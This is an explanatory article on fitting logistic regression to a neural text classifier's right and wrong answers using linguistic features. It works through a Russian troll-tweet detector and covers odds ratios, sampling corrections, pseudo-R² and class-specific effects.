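# Explaining a Neural Text Classifier's Errors with Logistic Regression on Linguistic Features

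## What the method does and the statistics behind it

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Many classifiers today are neural networks. Developers train a network on texts whose class they already know, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its answers mostly agree with the known classes. The weights determine how the network classifies a text, but a person cannot read them as a rule.

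Developers test a trained classifier by running it on a test set, a collection of texts kept out of training. Each text has a true label, the class that the dataset records for it, usually because a person assigned it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, call such human judgements gold labels. Accuracy is the share of test texts for which the classifier's answer matches the true label. An accuracy of 86% means that 14 in every hundred answers are wrong, but it doesn't show which 14. They may be the answers for short texts, texts full of rare words, or texts that someone labelled carelessly.

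An error regression uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to a set of measurements. The outcome is correctness, which is 1 if the classifier's prediction matches the true label and 0 if it does not. The measurements are linguistic features, which are numbers or categories computed from the text, such as its length or the average frequency of its words. The result is a short equation that estimates how likely the classifier is to label a text correctly, given the text's features.

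The practice grew out of error analysis in speech recognition. Researchers had studied for years which words their systems get wrong, but they mostly tested one suspected cause at a time. Linguists were also starting to use regression models for data with many overlapping influences. Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010), in *Which words are hard to recognize?*, combined the two approaches to study recognition errors in telephone speech. Monakhov (2019), in *Trolljäger*, fitted this kind of regression to the right and wrong answers of a neural network that detects tweets by paid trolls. Later studies vary the design. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) uses logistic regression to detect language models' errors from properties of the input, such as how improbable its words are under the model. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) relates errors to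 features such as the presence of Sheng, a Kenyan urban slang, but uses ordinary linear regression because its outcome is the size and direction of the error.

People choose logistic regression for this work mainly because they can put each coefficient into words and test it. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) gives this as the first reason for using logistic regression on its 17 features instead of a more elaborate model. In that paper the regression is itself the classifier, but the same reason applies to a regression that describes another classifier's errors. Logistic regression also lets the analyst test whether a feature is associated with an outcome after accounting for the other features in the equation, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

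### The procedure

The analyst first runs the trained classifier on labelled texts that were not used to train it. A large network can partly memorise its training texts, so the few errors it still makes on them are a poor guide to its errors on other texts. The analyst then compares each prediction with the true label, which gives a column of ones and zeros showing which predictions were wrong.

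The analyst then computes the features for every text, whether the classifier labeled it correctly or not, which gives a table with one row per text. A row might contain a correctness value of 0, a length of 9 words, and a proportion of distinct words of 0.89.

Statistical software fits the regression to this table by searching for the coefficients that make the observed ones and zeros most probable. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this search can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it, whereas the training of a neural network offers no such guarantee. Before interpreting the coefficients, the analyst checks whether some features nearly duplicate one another and whether the equation still predicts correctness on texts left out of the fit. Interpreting the coefficients requires some familiarity with odds.

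### Odds, log-odds and the equation

If a classifier gets a text right with probability p, the odds of a right answer are p/(1−p). A probability of 80% gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four right answers for each wrong one. An odds ratio is one such odds divided by another, such as the odds for long texts divided by the odds for short ones. Jurafsky and Martin call p/(1−p) itself the odds ratio, but most statisticians would call it the odds.

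Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Their use is technical. A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so a straight-line equation for it would sooner or later produce impossible values. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 0 standing for a probability of one half, and a straight line can do no harm there. Logistic regression therefore takes the form

log(p/(1−p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + bkxk

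where x1 to xk are the features of a text, b1 to bk are their coefficients, and b0, the intercept, is the log-odds of a right answer when every feature equals zero. To return from log-odds z to a probability, one computes p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

An invented example shows all of this at work. Suppose a classifier has processed 1,000 test texts, 400 short and 600 long.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Odds of a right answer |
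|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts | 320 | 80 | 80% | 320/80 = 4 |
| Long texts | 540 | 60 | 90% | 540/60 = 9 |

The odds ratio for long against short texts is 9/4 = 2.25. To get the same figure from a regression, let x be 1 for a long text and 0 for a short one. For short texts the log-odds equal b0, so b0 = ln 4 = 1.386. For long texts they equal b0 + b1 = ln 9 = 2.197, so b1 = 0.811, and e^0.811 = 2.25. For any feature without an interaction term, e raised to the power of its coefficient is the factor by which the odds change when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The log-odds also convert back to a probability. For a long text, 1/(1 + e^(−2.197)) = 0.90, which is the accuracy in the table.

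A coefficient may be small just because the feature is measured in small units. If the analyst measures length in words and finds a coefficient of 0.03, each extra word multiplies the odds by only 1.03, but ten extra words multiply them by e^0.3, or 1.35.

If 90% of long texts and 80% of shorter ones are classified correctly, the odds ratio is 2.25, but long texts are only 1.125 times as likely to be classified correctly. The gain in accuracy for a given odds ratio also depends on the starting probability. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 raises a probability of 50% to 69%, but one of 99% only to 99.6%. An analyst who wants to say how much a feature matters in practice therefore has to convert the odds ratio back to probabilities at a stated starting point.

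Odds ratios have offsetting advantages, which Bland and Altman (2000) demonstrate in *The odds ratio* with a table of children with hay fever and eczema. Reversing the coding of one variable inverts the ratio. If the analyst of the invented table had coded errors as 1, as Goldwater and colleagues did, the odds ratio would be 1/2.25 = 0.44 and the coefficient −0.811, with no change in the finding. A reader of such a study should therefore check the coding first. The ratio is also the same whether one compares rows or columns. The odds that a text is long are 540/320 among the right answers and 60/80 among the wrong ones, and dividing the first by the second again gives 2.25. For this reason, an analyst with far more right answers than wrong ones can discard half of the right ones at random without changing the odds ratio, apart from sampling noise, although the intercept and the apparent accuracy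 will change.

### How certain the estimate is

Another 1,000 texts from the same source would have given a somewhat different odds ratio. The standard error measures how much an estimate tends to vary from sample to sample. Bland and Altman calculate the standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio from a two-by-two table by adding the reciprocals of the four counts and taking the square root. Here that is √(1/320 + 1/80 + 1/540 + 1/60) = 0.185.

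A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.449 to 1.173 on the log scale, or 1.57 to 3.23 as odds ratios. About 95 of 100 repeated samples would give an interval that contains the underlying value. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association between length and correctness. The whole interval is above 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the difference.

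With a tenth of the texts and the same proportions, the counts would be 32, 8, 54 and 6. The odds ratio would still be 2.25, but its interval would run from 0.72 to 7.07, so the analyst could not rule out that length makes no difference or works the other way. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small counts, which in a good classifier are the errors. The precision of an error regression therefore depends less on the number of texts than on the number the classifier got wrong. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of the English verb *consider*, recommends error analysis even where accuracy is high, but one of its two annotation tasks left just 14 errors to analyse. It sensibly reports error rates by decade and register, since 14 errors are too few for a regression with several features.

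### Other ways of studying a classifier's errors

The obvious alternative is to read the errors. *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) collected film and product reviews that all its classifiers got wrong, sampled 60 from each of three datasets, and had four people judge each text. The judges decided whether the model or the human label was wrong and picked a reason from a list. Sarcasm accounted for more than 23% of the cases in film reviews, and ambivalence for 40% in product reviews. In about a third of the sampled product reviews, the judges found the human label wrong. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) also examined errors directly, checking 180 mismatches against the original grammar books.

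Reading the misclassified texts reveals things that word counts can't, such as sarcasm and wrong labels, but it doesn't show whether they are more common in those texts than in correctly classified ones. If 40% of misclassified product reviews are ambivalent, ambivalence may be a cause of error, or 40% of all product reviews may be ambivalent. Telling which is true requires looking at the correctly classified reviews too. An error regression compares both groups, but only on the features the analyst thought to measure.

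A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. Its outcome is the class that the classifier predicts, whether or not the prediction is right, so it can be fitted without true labels. A classifier's predictions can follow simple patterns more closely than the true classes do. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022), simple word patterns were only weakly informative about the actual verdicts on Reddit posts, but considerably more informative about the verdicts that BERT, a widely used language model, assigned to the same posts.

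Attribution methods score each word in a single text by its contribution to the prediction. In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022), an analyst used such scores to inspect misclassified reviews and traced some of the errors to the word "dvd", which the model had learned to associate with negative opinions. Word scores can reveal a specific flaw like this one, but they do not measure how accuracy varies with length or vocabulary across thousands of texts.

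### Correctness is not prediction

A surrogate models only the classifier's answer, but correctness also depends on the true label, and a feature can be related to correctness through either. An example that Jurafsky and Martin use for a different purpose shows words related to correctness only through the label. Out of a million tweets, 100 are about a certain company's pies, and a useless classifier labels every tweet "not about pie." Its accuracy is 99.99%. All 100 errors are tweets about pie, so an error regression would show that words like "crust" sharply lower the odds of a correct answer, even though the classifier doesn't use the words at all. A surrogate would have nothing to model, since the prediction never varies, and an attribution method would give every word a score of zero. The regression would be correct about where the errors are but would mislead anyone who took it for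 a description of how the classifier decides.

In less extreme cases, the sign of a feature's coefficient depends on the true label. Suppose that each extra unit of length adds b to the log-odds that a classifier answers "present" when asked whether a text mentions something. If the true label is "present", that answer is right, so length adds b to the log-odds of correctness. If the true label is "absent", the same answer is wrong, so length subtracts b. The error regression therefore has opposite coefficients for the two labels, even though the classifier's tendency is the same for both. If the analyst pools the texts, the regression gives a blend of the two coefficients that depends on how common each label is.

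Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, used seven language models to record features of rituals, such as dancing or singing, from 567 ethnographic texts. They modelled correctness separately for features that were truly present and truly absent. Longer texts slightly raised the odds of a correct answer when the feature was present, with an odds ratio of 1.08. When it was absent, each standard deviation increase in log-transformed length multiplied the odds by 0.58. If length had only made the models more likely to answer "present", by the same amount in both groups, the first ratio should have been near 1/0.58, or 1.72. It was much smaller, so longer texts seem to have increased false positives more than correct detections. About 84% of the cases were absences, so a single pooled coefficient would mostly have reflected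 those.

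## A worked case: which tweets a troll detector gets right

In 2018 the US Justice Department charged 13 Russians connected with the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation in St. Petersburg, with interfering in the 2016 presidential election. They had allegedly posed as Americans on social media to stir up political conflict. Monakhov trained a neural network to tell whether a tweet came from an IRA account or a member of the US Congress, then fitted an error regression to the network's answers on 60,000 test tweets. The article gives enough figures for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic, but some of its wording and numbers need correcting.

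### The tweets and the network

The troll tweets came from a public collection by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University. It contains almost three million tweets, mostly from 2015 to 2017, by 2,848 accounts that a congressional committee had linked to the IRA. For comparison, Monakhov wanted a similarly large set of political tweets whose authors were beyond suspicion, so he chose 1.47 million tweets from more than 1,000 congressional accounts. These run from June 2017 to June 2019, so the two collections overlap by less than a year. A network could therefore separate many of the tweets by the news events they mention, without relying on the trolls' style.

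Monakhov removed web addresses, hashtags, emojis, punctuation and digits from every tweet, reduced each word to its dictionary form, and deleted function words such as pronouns and articles. "Hillary Clinton barks like a dog to make a point about the GOP" became eight words: hillary, clinton, bark, like, dog, make, point, gop. The regression features are measured on these cleaned lists, so a tweet's length is the number of words left after cleaning.

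Monakhov drew a random sample of 300,000 from the cleaned tweets, 53% of them by trolls, and used 240,000 to develop the networks and 60,000 to test them. A simple network reached 87% accuracy on the test tweets. A bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text both forwards and backwards and carries information from each word to the next, reached 89%. The same design reached 91% when it started from pretrained embeddings. These represent each word as a list of 100 numbers, which a program called Word2Vec had computed so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. This last network got about 54,650 test tweets right and 5,350 wrong.

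The 91% measures how well the network separates these two collections, which is a narrower task than detecting trolls. When Monakhov ran the network on 32,804 tweets by Donald Trump, it classified 67% of them as troll tweets. The network had only two classes, so this means that most of Trump's tweets resembled the IRA's more than Congress's.

Networks of this kind are now outdated. *Financial Text Classification Based On rLoRA Finetuning On Qwen3-8B model* (2025) lists LSTMs among the early deep-learning classifiers, before BERT and large language models. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) compares today's two main options: BERT-type models trained further on labelled examples, and large language models that classify from a written instruction alone. The regression step does not depend on the type of classifier, so an analyst could also apply it to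 a current language model, though the coefficients might be quite different.

### The seven predictors

Monakhov considered only features based on how often words occur and which other words they occur with, reasoning that a network of this kind has no other information. Monakhov illustrates these features with a 14-word tweet that includes "time" (twice), "stop", "deaf", "ear" and "end".

Three of the seven features describe how closely the words of a tweet are related. They are the mean, standard deviation and range of the cosine similarities between all pairs of words in the tweet. Cosine similarity compares two words' embeddings and is close to 1 for words that occur in similar contexts and around 0 or below for words that don't. In the example tweet the most similar pair is "stop" and "end", at 0.61, and the least similar is "ear" and "end", at −0.24. Monakhov dropped all three features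 because removing them did not make the regression fit noticeably worse. But the article gives the range for the example tweet as 0.37, when 0.61 minus −0.24 is 0.85. If the same mistake affects the whole column, the range Monakhov dropped was a different quantity from the one the article describes.

Four features remained.

| Feature | How Monakhov computed it | Example tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean word frequency | Average number of times the tweet's words occur in the sample | 681 |
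| Relative length | Number of words divided by the average for all test tweets, 11.57 | 1.21 |
| Unique words ratio | Average rank of the tweet's words in a list that runs from the most to the least frequent word | 1,416 |
| Cross-tweet words representation | A score that rises with the number of words found mainly or only among the right answers, or mainly or only among the wrong ones | 5.43 |

The name "unique words ratio" is misleading, since the feature is an average rank. "Trump", the most frequent word, has rank 1, "today" has rank 2, and a word that occurs once has a rank in the tens of thousands, so a high value means the tweet contains rare words.

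Mean word frequency depends mostly on a tweet's common words, while this measure depends mostly on its rare ones. In the example tweet, "time" occurs twice and accounts for half of the total frequency because it appears 2,432 times in the sample. "Ear" appears nine times in the sample, so it adds almost nothing to the total, but its high rank raises the average rank. A tweet that mixes very common and very rare words can therefore score high on both measures, even though they look like inverses.

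The last feature is a ratio computed from the words in a tweet. Each word that occurs only in tweets the detector classified correctly, or only in tweets it misclassified, adds 1.1 to the numerator. Each word that occurs in both groups but is relatively more common in one adds 0.5. Either kind adds 0.1 to the denominator. The example tweet has one word of the first kind, "deaf", and 13 of the second, which gives 7.6/1.4 = 5.43. Monakhov computed this predictor partly from the outcome it is supposed to predict, so its coefficient is much less trustworthy than the others.

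### The final equation

The network had given ten right answers for every wrong one. Monakhov randomly sampled 4,000 of each and later removed five unusual tweets. After trying several combinations of predictors, Monakhov chose the four features above and one interaction term, the product of relative length and unique words ratio. A positive coefficient means the network is more often right when the feature is high.

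| Term | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.38 (0.03) | 1.47 | 1.37 to 1.58 |
| Mean word frequency | −0.38 (0.03) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.72 |
| Relative length | 0.41 (0.03) | 1.51 | 1.40 to 1.63 |
| Unique words ratio | −3.12 (0.09) | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Cross-tweet words representation | 4.14 (0.11) | 63.06 | 50.62 to 79.18 |
| Relative length × unique words ratio | −0.39 (0.05) | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.74 |

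The 1.47 beside the intercept is the odds of a right answer for an average tweet, and the other figures in that column are ratios. The table gives e^−0.38 as 0.67, but the correct value is 0.68. Monakhov seems to have cut the numbers off after two decimals instead of rounding them, which makes no practical difference.

### Putting the main effects into words

A main effect is the coefficient of a single feature rather than of a product of features. The odds ratio of 0.67 for word frequency means that each one-unit increase lowers the odds of a right answer by a third. The article describes the odds as becoming "0.67 times lower", which a reader could take to mean a fall of two thirds. Grogan-Kaylor (2024), in *Describing Odds Ratios*, describes a ratio of 0.25 correctly in two ways, as odds that are 25% of the other group's odds or as odds that are 75% lower. The wording matters most for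 the unique words ratio, where the odds fall by 96% but "0.04 times lower" suggests a very small change.

The article also describes each change as happening "with every increase" in a feature, without stating the size of the increase. It can't be one rank for the unique words ratio. At −3.12 per rank, raising a tweet's average rank from 1,416 to 1,426 would divide its odds by e^31, and no classifier is that sensitive. Monakhov centred the features on their means with an R function called normalize(), but did not name the package it came from. The version in the BBmisc package subtracts the mean and, by default, also divides by the standard deviation. One unit is therefore presumably one standard deviation, a measure of how far tweets typically lie from the average.

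Standardising sets each feature's average to zero, so the intercept describes a tweet that is average in every respect rather than one with no words. It also makes the coefficients roughly comparable in size. However, the article does not print the standard deviations, so the odds ratio of 1.51 for length can't be converted into an effect per word. The raw counts agree with its direction, since the tweets the network got right averaged 11.8 words and those it got wrong averaged 9.0.

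Word frequency and unique words ratio can both have negative coefficients, even though one is high for common words and the other for rare ones, because the two averages are driven by different words. The network does worse on tweets with very frequent words when average rank is held fixed, and on tweets with very rare words when average frequency is held fixed. The model also includes the product of length and unique words ratio, so the separate coefficient for each applies only when the other is at its average.

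An odds ratio also depends on which other predictors are in the equation. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2018) explain in *Odds Ratios* that adding a useful predictor generally changes the odds ratios of the others, even when it is unrelated to them. For this reason, they advise against comparing the size of odds ratios between studies. The 1.51 for length in tweets and the 1.08 that Goodall and colleagues found for length in ethnographic texts therefore do not show that length matters more in tweets.

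### What the balanced sample changes

The network was right 91% of the time, but in the balanced sample it appears to be right only half the time. Discarding right answers at random shifts the intercept but need not change the odds ratios, as in the invented table of short and long texts. Monakhov's counts show why.

Monakhov kept 4,000 of the network's 54,650 right answers (7.3%) and 4,000 of its 5,350 wrong ones (74.8%). Because a tweet's chance of selection depended only on whether the network got it right, sampling divided the odds of a right answer by about 10.2 for every kind of tweet, which left the odds ratios unchanged. Suppose the test set contained 9,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers for one kind of tweet, and 8,000 right and 400 wrong for another. The odds of a right answer are 9 and 20, and the odds ratio is 2.22. The balanced sample would contain about 659 right and 748 wrong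 answers for the first kind, and 586 right and 299 wrong for the second. The odds fall to 0.88 and 1.96, but their ratio is still 2.22.

On the log scale, dividing by a constant becomes subtracting one. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the general result in a few lines from Bayes' rule. If f(x) is the log-odds of the outcome for a text with features x in the full data, then in the sample it is

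g(x) = f(x) + ln(a1/a0)

where a1 is the share of right answers that the analyst keeps and a0 the share of wrong ones. The added term contains no x. It moves the whole line up or down without tilting it, so it changes the intercept and leaves the slopes alone.

Epidemiologists have long relied on this. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't, and the researchers decide how many of each to include. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) showed that researchers can fit an ordinary logistic regression to such data as if they had followed a population to see who fell ill, and still get valid odds ratios and standard errors.

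King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the correction for the intercept. If the share of ones is τ in the full data and ȳ in the sample, the corrected intercept is

b0 − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

With a balanced sample, ȳ is one half, so the second fraction equals 1 and the correction adds the log-odds of a right answer in the full data to the intercept. For the troll detector, those log-odds are ln(54,650/5,350) = 2.32, which raises the intercept from 0.38 to 2.70.

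King and Zeng allow this only if the analyst samples each group at random or takes all of it, and does not select on the features in only one group. Taking wrong answers from all tweets but right answers only from long ones, for example, would bias the coefficient for length. Monakhov's random draw meets these conditions.

The requirement that the equation have the right form is harder to satisfy. Fithian and Hastie use an invented disease to show what can happen when the form is wrong. Eating oatmeal raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else, but the regression has no interaction term, so it fits a single coefficient for oatmeal. Fitted to the whole population, it gives an odds ratio of about 4.0. Fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it gives 0.44, which makes oatmeal appear protective. The estimates differ because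 logistic regression gives most weight to people whose probability of disease is near one half, and balancing the sample changes which people those are.

No error regression has exactly the right form, and Monakhov's final equation omits some products that had improved the fit, so its slopes probably depend somewhat on the balancing, though the article doesn't show how much. King and Zeng describe an alternative that is more robust to a wrong form, in which each case is weighted to restore the two groups' true proportions. Here, each right answer would count 1.82 times and each wrong one 0.18 times. The usual standard errors are then badly wrong and need a separate correction.

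The simplest solution is to skip balancing. Balancing saves effort where data are hard to collect, as in King and Zeng's field, where a researcher may have 1,042 cases of war among 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries and must collect every variable for each. But an analyst who has already run a classifier on 60,000 tweets can easily compute word frequencies for all of them. The gain in precision from using them all is moderate. For a yes-or-no feature that half of the tweets in each group have, 4,000 right and 4,000 wrong answers give a log odds ratio with a standard error of 0.045. With 20,000 right answers it would be 0.035, and with all 53,300 that Monakhov didn't reserve for later testing it would be 0.033. The number of errors soon limits the precision, which is why King and Zeng see little use in collecting more than two to five times as many cases of the common outcome as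 of the rare one. Using all the tweets would, however, have made it unnecessary to correct the intercept.

### From odds to percentage points

For a tweet that is average on every feature, the printed intercept of 0.38 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.38), or 59%, that the network classifies it correctly. The corrected intercept of 2.70 gives 94%. Without the correction, the table would suggest that the network is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss on an ordinary tweet.

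The correction also changes what each coefficient means in practice. In the table below, one feature at a time increases by one unit while the others stay at their averages.

| One unit more of | Odds ratio | Balanced sample, starting from 59.4% | Corrected, starting from 93.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean word frequency | 0.67 | 50.0% (−9.4 points) | 91.1% (−2.6 points) |
| Relative length | 1.51 | 68.8% (+9.4 points) | 95.7% (+2.0 points) |
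| Unique words ratio | 0.04 | 6.1% (−53.3 points) | 39.7% (−54.0 points) |
| Cross-tweet words representation | 63.06 | 98.9% (+39.5 points) | 99.9% (+6.2 points) |

Reducing the odds of a correct answer by a third lowers the network's chance of classifying the average tweet correctly by 2.6 percentage points. In the balanced sample, the same coefficient seems to lower it by 9.4 points. The last two rows show that the odds ratio alone can be a poor guide to the size of the change. Multiplying the odds by 63 adds only 6.2 points, because the chance of a correct answer for an average tweet is already close to 100%, whereas dividing them by about 23 subtracts 54. *Odds Ratios and Risk Ratios* (Bakker, 2026) has a similar example from a library, where on-time return rates of 95% and 97% give an odds ratio of 0.59.

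The averages behind the 94% come from the balanced sample, in which the network misclassified half of the tweets, so this "average tweet" is harder for the network than a typical tweet from the test set. Its probability of being classified correctly is still above the network's overall accuracy of 91%, because difficult tweets can fall far below 94%, while easy ones can exceed it by at most six points.

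An analyst who has the data can average a feature's effect over all the texts instead of relying on a single average text. *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory* (2026) reports such average marginal effects from a logistic regression on whether players correctly answer questions about famous people. For every answer, it computes how much the predicted probability would change if, say, the player came from the famous person's country, and then averages those changes. In an error regression, this gives one number in percentage points that accounts for both easy and difficult texts. If the sample is balanced, the analyst must first correct the intercept and weight the texts back to their true proportions. Otherwise, the average will describe a classifier that is wrong half the time.

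### How well the equation fits

Monakhov tested the final equation on 2,700 tweets not used to fit it. Again, the detector had classified half of them correctly. The equation correctly predicted whether the detector was right for 85.89% of the tweets, or 2,319, where guessing would give about 50%. The circular predictor also contributes to this score, because Monakhov computed it from all 60,000 test tweets, including these 2,700.

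The article also reports a pseudo-R² of 0.36. In linear regression, R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors account for. Logistic regression has no exact equivalent, but it has several substitutes, and McFadden's is among the most common. It starts from the log-likelihood, which is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability the equation gave to each tweet's actual outcome and adding these up over all tweets. A perfect equation would score 0, and worse ones score further below 0.

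An equation with only an intercept gives every tweet in the balanced sample a probability of one half. With 7,995 tweets its log-likelihood is 7,995 × ln 0.5 = −5,542. The article reports a likelihood-ratio statistic of 4,095.4, which is twice the improvement that the predictors bring, so the full equation scores −5,542 + 2,048 = −3,494. McFadden's measure is then

1 − (−3,494)/(−5,542) = 0.37

which agrees with the printed 0.36 if Monakhov cut that figure off as well. The predictors have removed 37% of the distance between the intercept-only equation and a perfect one. Put differently, the typical probability that the equation gives to the actual outcome, as a geometric mean, rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

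One can read the McFadden value of 0.37 as the share of the initial uncertainty that the predictors remove, because *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no outcomes McFadden's measure coincides with one from information theory. The value is not a share of variance, although Monakhov describes the similar value for an earlier version of the equation as variance explained. Nor does it mean that the equation accounts for 37% of the network's errors or predicts 37% of the outcomes correctly. Ugba and Gertheiss (2022), in *A Modification of McFadden's R^2 for Binary and Ordinal Response Models*, repeat an older criticism that there is no good way to tell whether a value between 0 and 1 is large or small.

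Other versions give different values for the same fit. Monakhov also reports 0.40 for the Cox and Snell measure and 0.53 for Nagelkerke's. The Cox and Snell measure cannot reach 1 even for a perfect equation. Its maximum is 0.75 in a balanced sample, and Nagelkerke's measure divides by that maximum, which turns 0.40 into 0.53. On the full test set, where 91% of the answers are right, the maximum would be 0.45. Ugba and Gertheiss propose squaring the ratio of the two log-likelihoods before subtracting it from 1, which would give 0.60 here. They propose this because in their simulations the result came closer to the R² of an underlying continuous measurement.

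According to UCLA OARC's *FAQ* on these measures, a pseudo-R² is meaningful only when compared with another of the same type, for the same outcome in the same data. Monakhov's pseudo-R² of 0.37 can therefore help to choose between two regression models for these 7,995 tweets, but not to judge whether this network's errors are easier to predict than those of another classifier on other texts.

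## Correctness as the outcome to be explained

A feature can affect correctness differently in each true class, so a regression that pools the classes can hide a real effect or show one that does not exist.

### An effect that pooling hides

Suppose a troll detector classifies 2,000 troll tweets and 2,000 genuine ones, and half the tweets in each group contain a word in all capitals. On tweets without such a word, the detector is right 90% of the time for both classes. All-caps words push its predictions towards "troll", so on tweets that contain them, it gets 98% of the troll tweets right but only 82% of the genuine ones.

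| | Right without capitals | Right with capitals | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll tweets | 900 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | 5.44 |
| Genuine tweets | 900 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 | 0.51 |
| All tweets | 1,800 of 2,000 | 1,800 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Capitals multiply the odds of a right answer by more than five for troll tweets and halve them for genuine ones. Pooling the two groups gives an odds ratio of 1, which would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that capitals are unrelated to the detector's errors.

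If trolls had written 80% of the tweets, accuracy on tweets with capitals would be 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 82% = 94.8%, and the pooled odds ratio would be 2.03. If they had written 20%, the accuracy would be 85.2% and the odds ratio 0.64. The detector responds to capitals in the same way in all three cases. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around an odds ratio that still depends on the mix of troll and other tweets.

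Pooling the classes can also create an effect that exists in neither. Suppose the detector ignores capitals and gets 95% of troll tweets and 85% of genuine tweets right, and that 80% of troll tweets but only 20% of genuine ones contain capitals. With equal numbers of each class, the detector gets 93% of the tweets with capitals right and 87% of the others, because most of the tweets with capitals are by trolls. This gives a pooled odds ratio of 1.99 for capitals.

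Data from a medical test show how large this effect can be. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, compared the cervical smear results of 1,781 women with a more thorough examination. Among women who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the smear detected 95% of abnormalities and cleared 76% of healthy women. Among the others, it detected 64% and cleared 93%. Abnormalities were present in 53% of the first group and 6% of the second, which implies that the smear was right for about 86% of HPV-positive women and 91% of the rest. A pooled regression would therefore give HPV an odds ratio of roughly 0.6 for a correct result, making it look like a cause of errors. If half the women in each group had had abnormalities, the smear would have been right for 85.5% of HPV-positive women and 78.5% of the rest, and HPV would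 have seemed to make it more reliable.

Monakhov's equation for the troll detector has no term for the true label, so each coefficient mixes the value it would have for troll tweets alone with the value it would have for congressional tweets alone.

### Keeping the true label in the analysis

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate regression for each true class, one for which troll tweets the detector misses and one for which genuine tweets it mistakes for trolls. But this does not directly test whether a feature's coefficients differ between the two classes by more than chance.

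A single regression can do that if it includes the true label and the product of the label with each feature. With one feature x, and with t equal to 1 for troll tweets and 0 for genuine ones, the equation is

log(p/(1−p)) = b0 + b1x + b2t + b3xt

In the first example, b1 is ln 0.51 = −0.68, the effect of capitals on genuine tweets. The coefficient b3 is 2.38, so the effect on troll tweets is −0.68 + 2.38 = 1.70, or ln 5.44. If the analyst adds the true label but not the product, the coefficient for capitals is still exactly zero, because the equation has only one effect for both classes. In the second example, where the detector ignores capitals, adding the label alone removes the false effect.

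It is risky to drop the product just because its coefficient isn't statistically significant. Elie and Coste warn that tests of such products have little power, and that a joint model mostly reflects the larger class. Most of the women in their data were healthy. Smoking appeared to affect the smear's accuracy overall, and the test for whether this effect differed between healthy and diseased women was not significant. But the smear detected 90% of abnormalities in smokers and 87% in non-smokers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

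A third approach makes the predicted class the outcome and uses the true label as a predictor. Elie and Coste did this for the smear test, with the test result as the outcome. If q is the probability that the detector answers "troll", the equation is

log(q/(1−q)) = a0 + a1t + a2x + a3xt

This equation contains the same information as the previous one, because a right answer is "troll" for a troll tweet and "genuine" for a genuine one. But its coefficients are easier to interpret if t is ½ for troll tweets and −½ for genuine ones. Then a1 measures how well the detector separates the classes when there are no capitals, a2 measures how far capitals shift its answers towards "troll", and a3 measures how much they improve the separation. In the first example, a1 is 4.39, a2 is 1.19 and a3 is 1.01, so capitals make the detector more likely to answer "troll" and also better at telling the classes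 apart. The shift alone would lower its accuracy on tweets with capitals to 85%, but the better separation brings it back to 90%.

Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, which describes how people or instruments decide whether a signal is present. Sensitivity is the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion is the amount of evidence needed for a "yes". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

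d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of signals that get a "yes", F is the share of non-signals that do, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A negative c means a bias toward answering "yes". For the troll detector, capitals raise d′ from 2.56 to 2.97 and lower c from 0 to −0.57. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a step-by-step tutorial on fitting such models.

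A single accuracy figure is not enough because models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors, as Dong and colleagues show. They tested whether language models call an external tool when, and only when, one is needed. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. In a regression predicting each model's errors, any feature that is more common when a call is needed would therefore be associated with more errors for gemma-2-9b and fewer for Phi-3.5-mini.

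A criterion can also shift simply because a model is biased toward one answer word. In a separate test of 16 models, Dong and colleagues reversed the wording of their questions so that "no" meant going ahead. They found that four of the models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because of a bias toward answering "no". An analyst who uses a language model as a yes-or-no classifier can run the same check before attributing a shift to the texts.

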